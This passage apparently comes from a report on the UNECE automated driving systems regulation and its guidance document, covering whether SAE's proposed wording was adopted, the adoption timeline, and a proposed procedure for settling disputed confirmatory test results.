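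By early December 2026, SAE's wording had not become law. The working group's status report of May 2026, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), lists three accepted proposals, none of them SAE's. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists late changes to the regulation, which concern numbering, fallback behaviour and data recording. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to the United Nations (2026).

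The wording could still appear in the guidance that accompanies the regulation. The drafters worked through nearly 60 requests for changes to the guidance in July 2026, but GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the September draft is too brief to show whether SAE's text is included. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the guidance is due to be considered for adoption in March 2027. It explains existing requirements and creates no new obligations, so an assessor could cite it to support varying a test but could not rely on it alone.

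UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) also proposes a procedure for disagreements over test results. If a confirmatory test appears to show a failure, the manufacturer runs the same test itself. If it gets the same result, it has to develop a remedy. If the results differ, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next. When the gap varies by a few tenths of a metre near the limit, honest testers will often get different results, and they can resolve the discrepancy quickly only if both have recorded what the other car in the scenario did.
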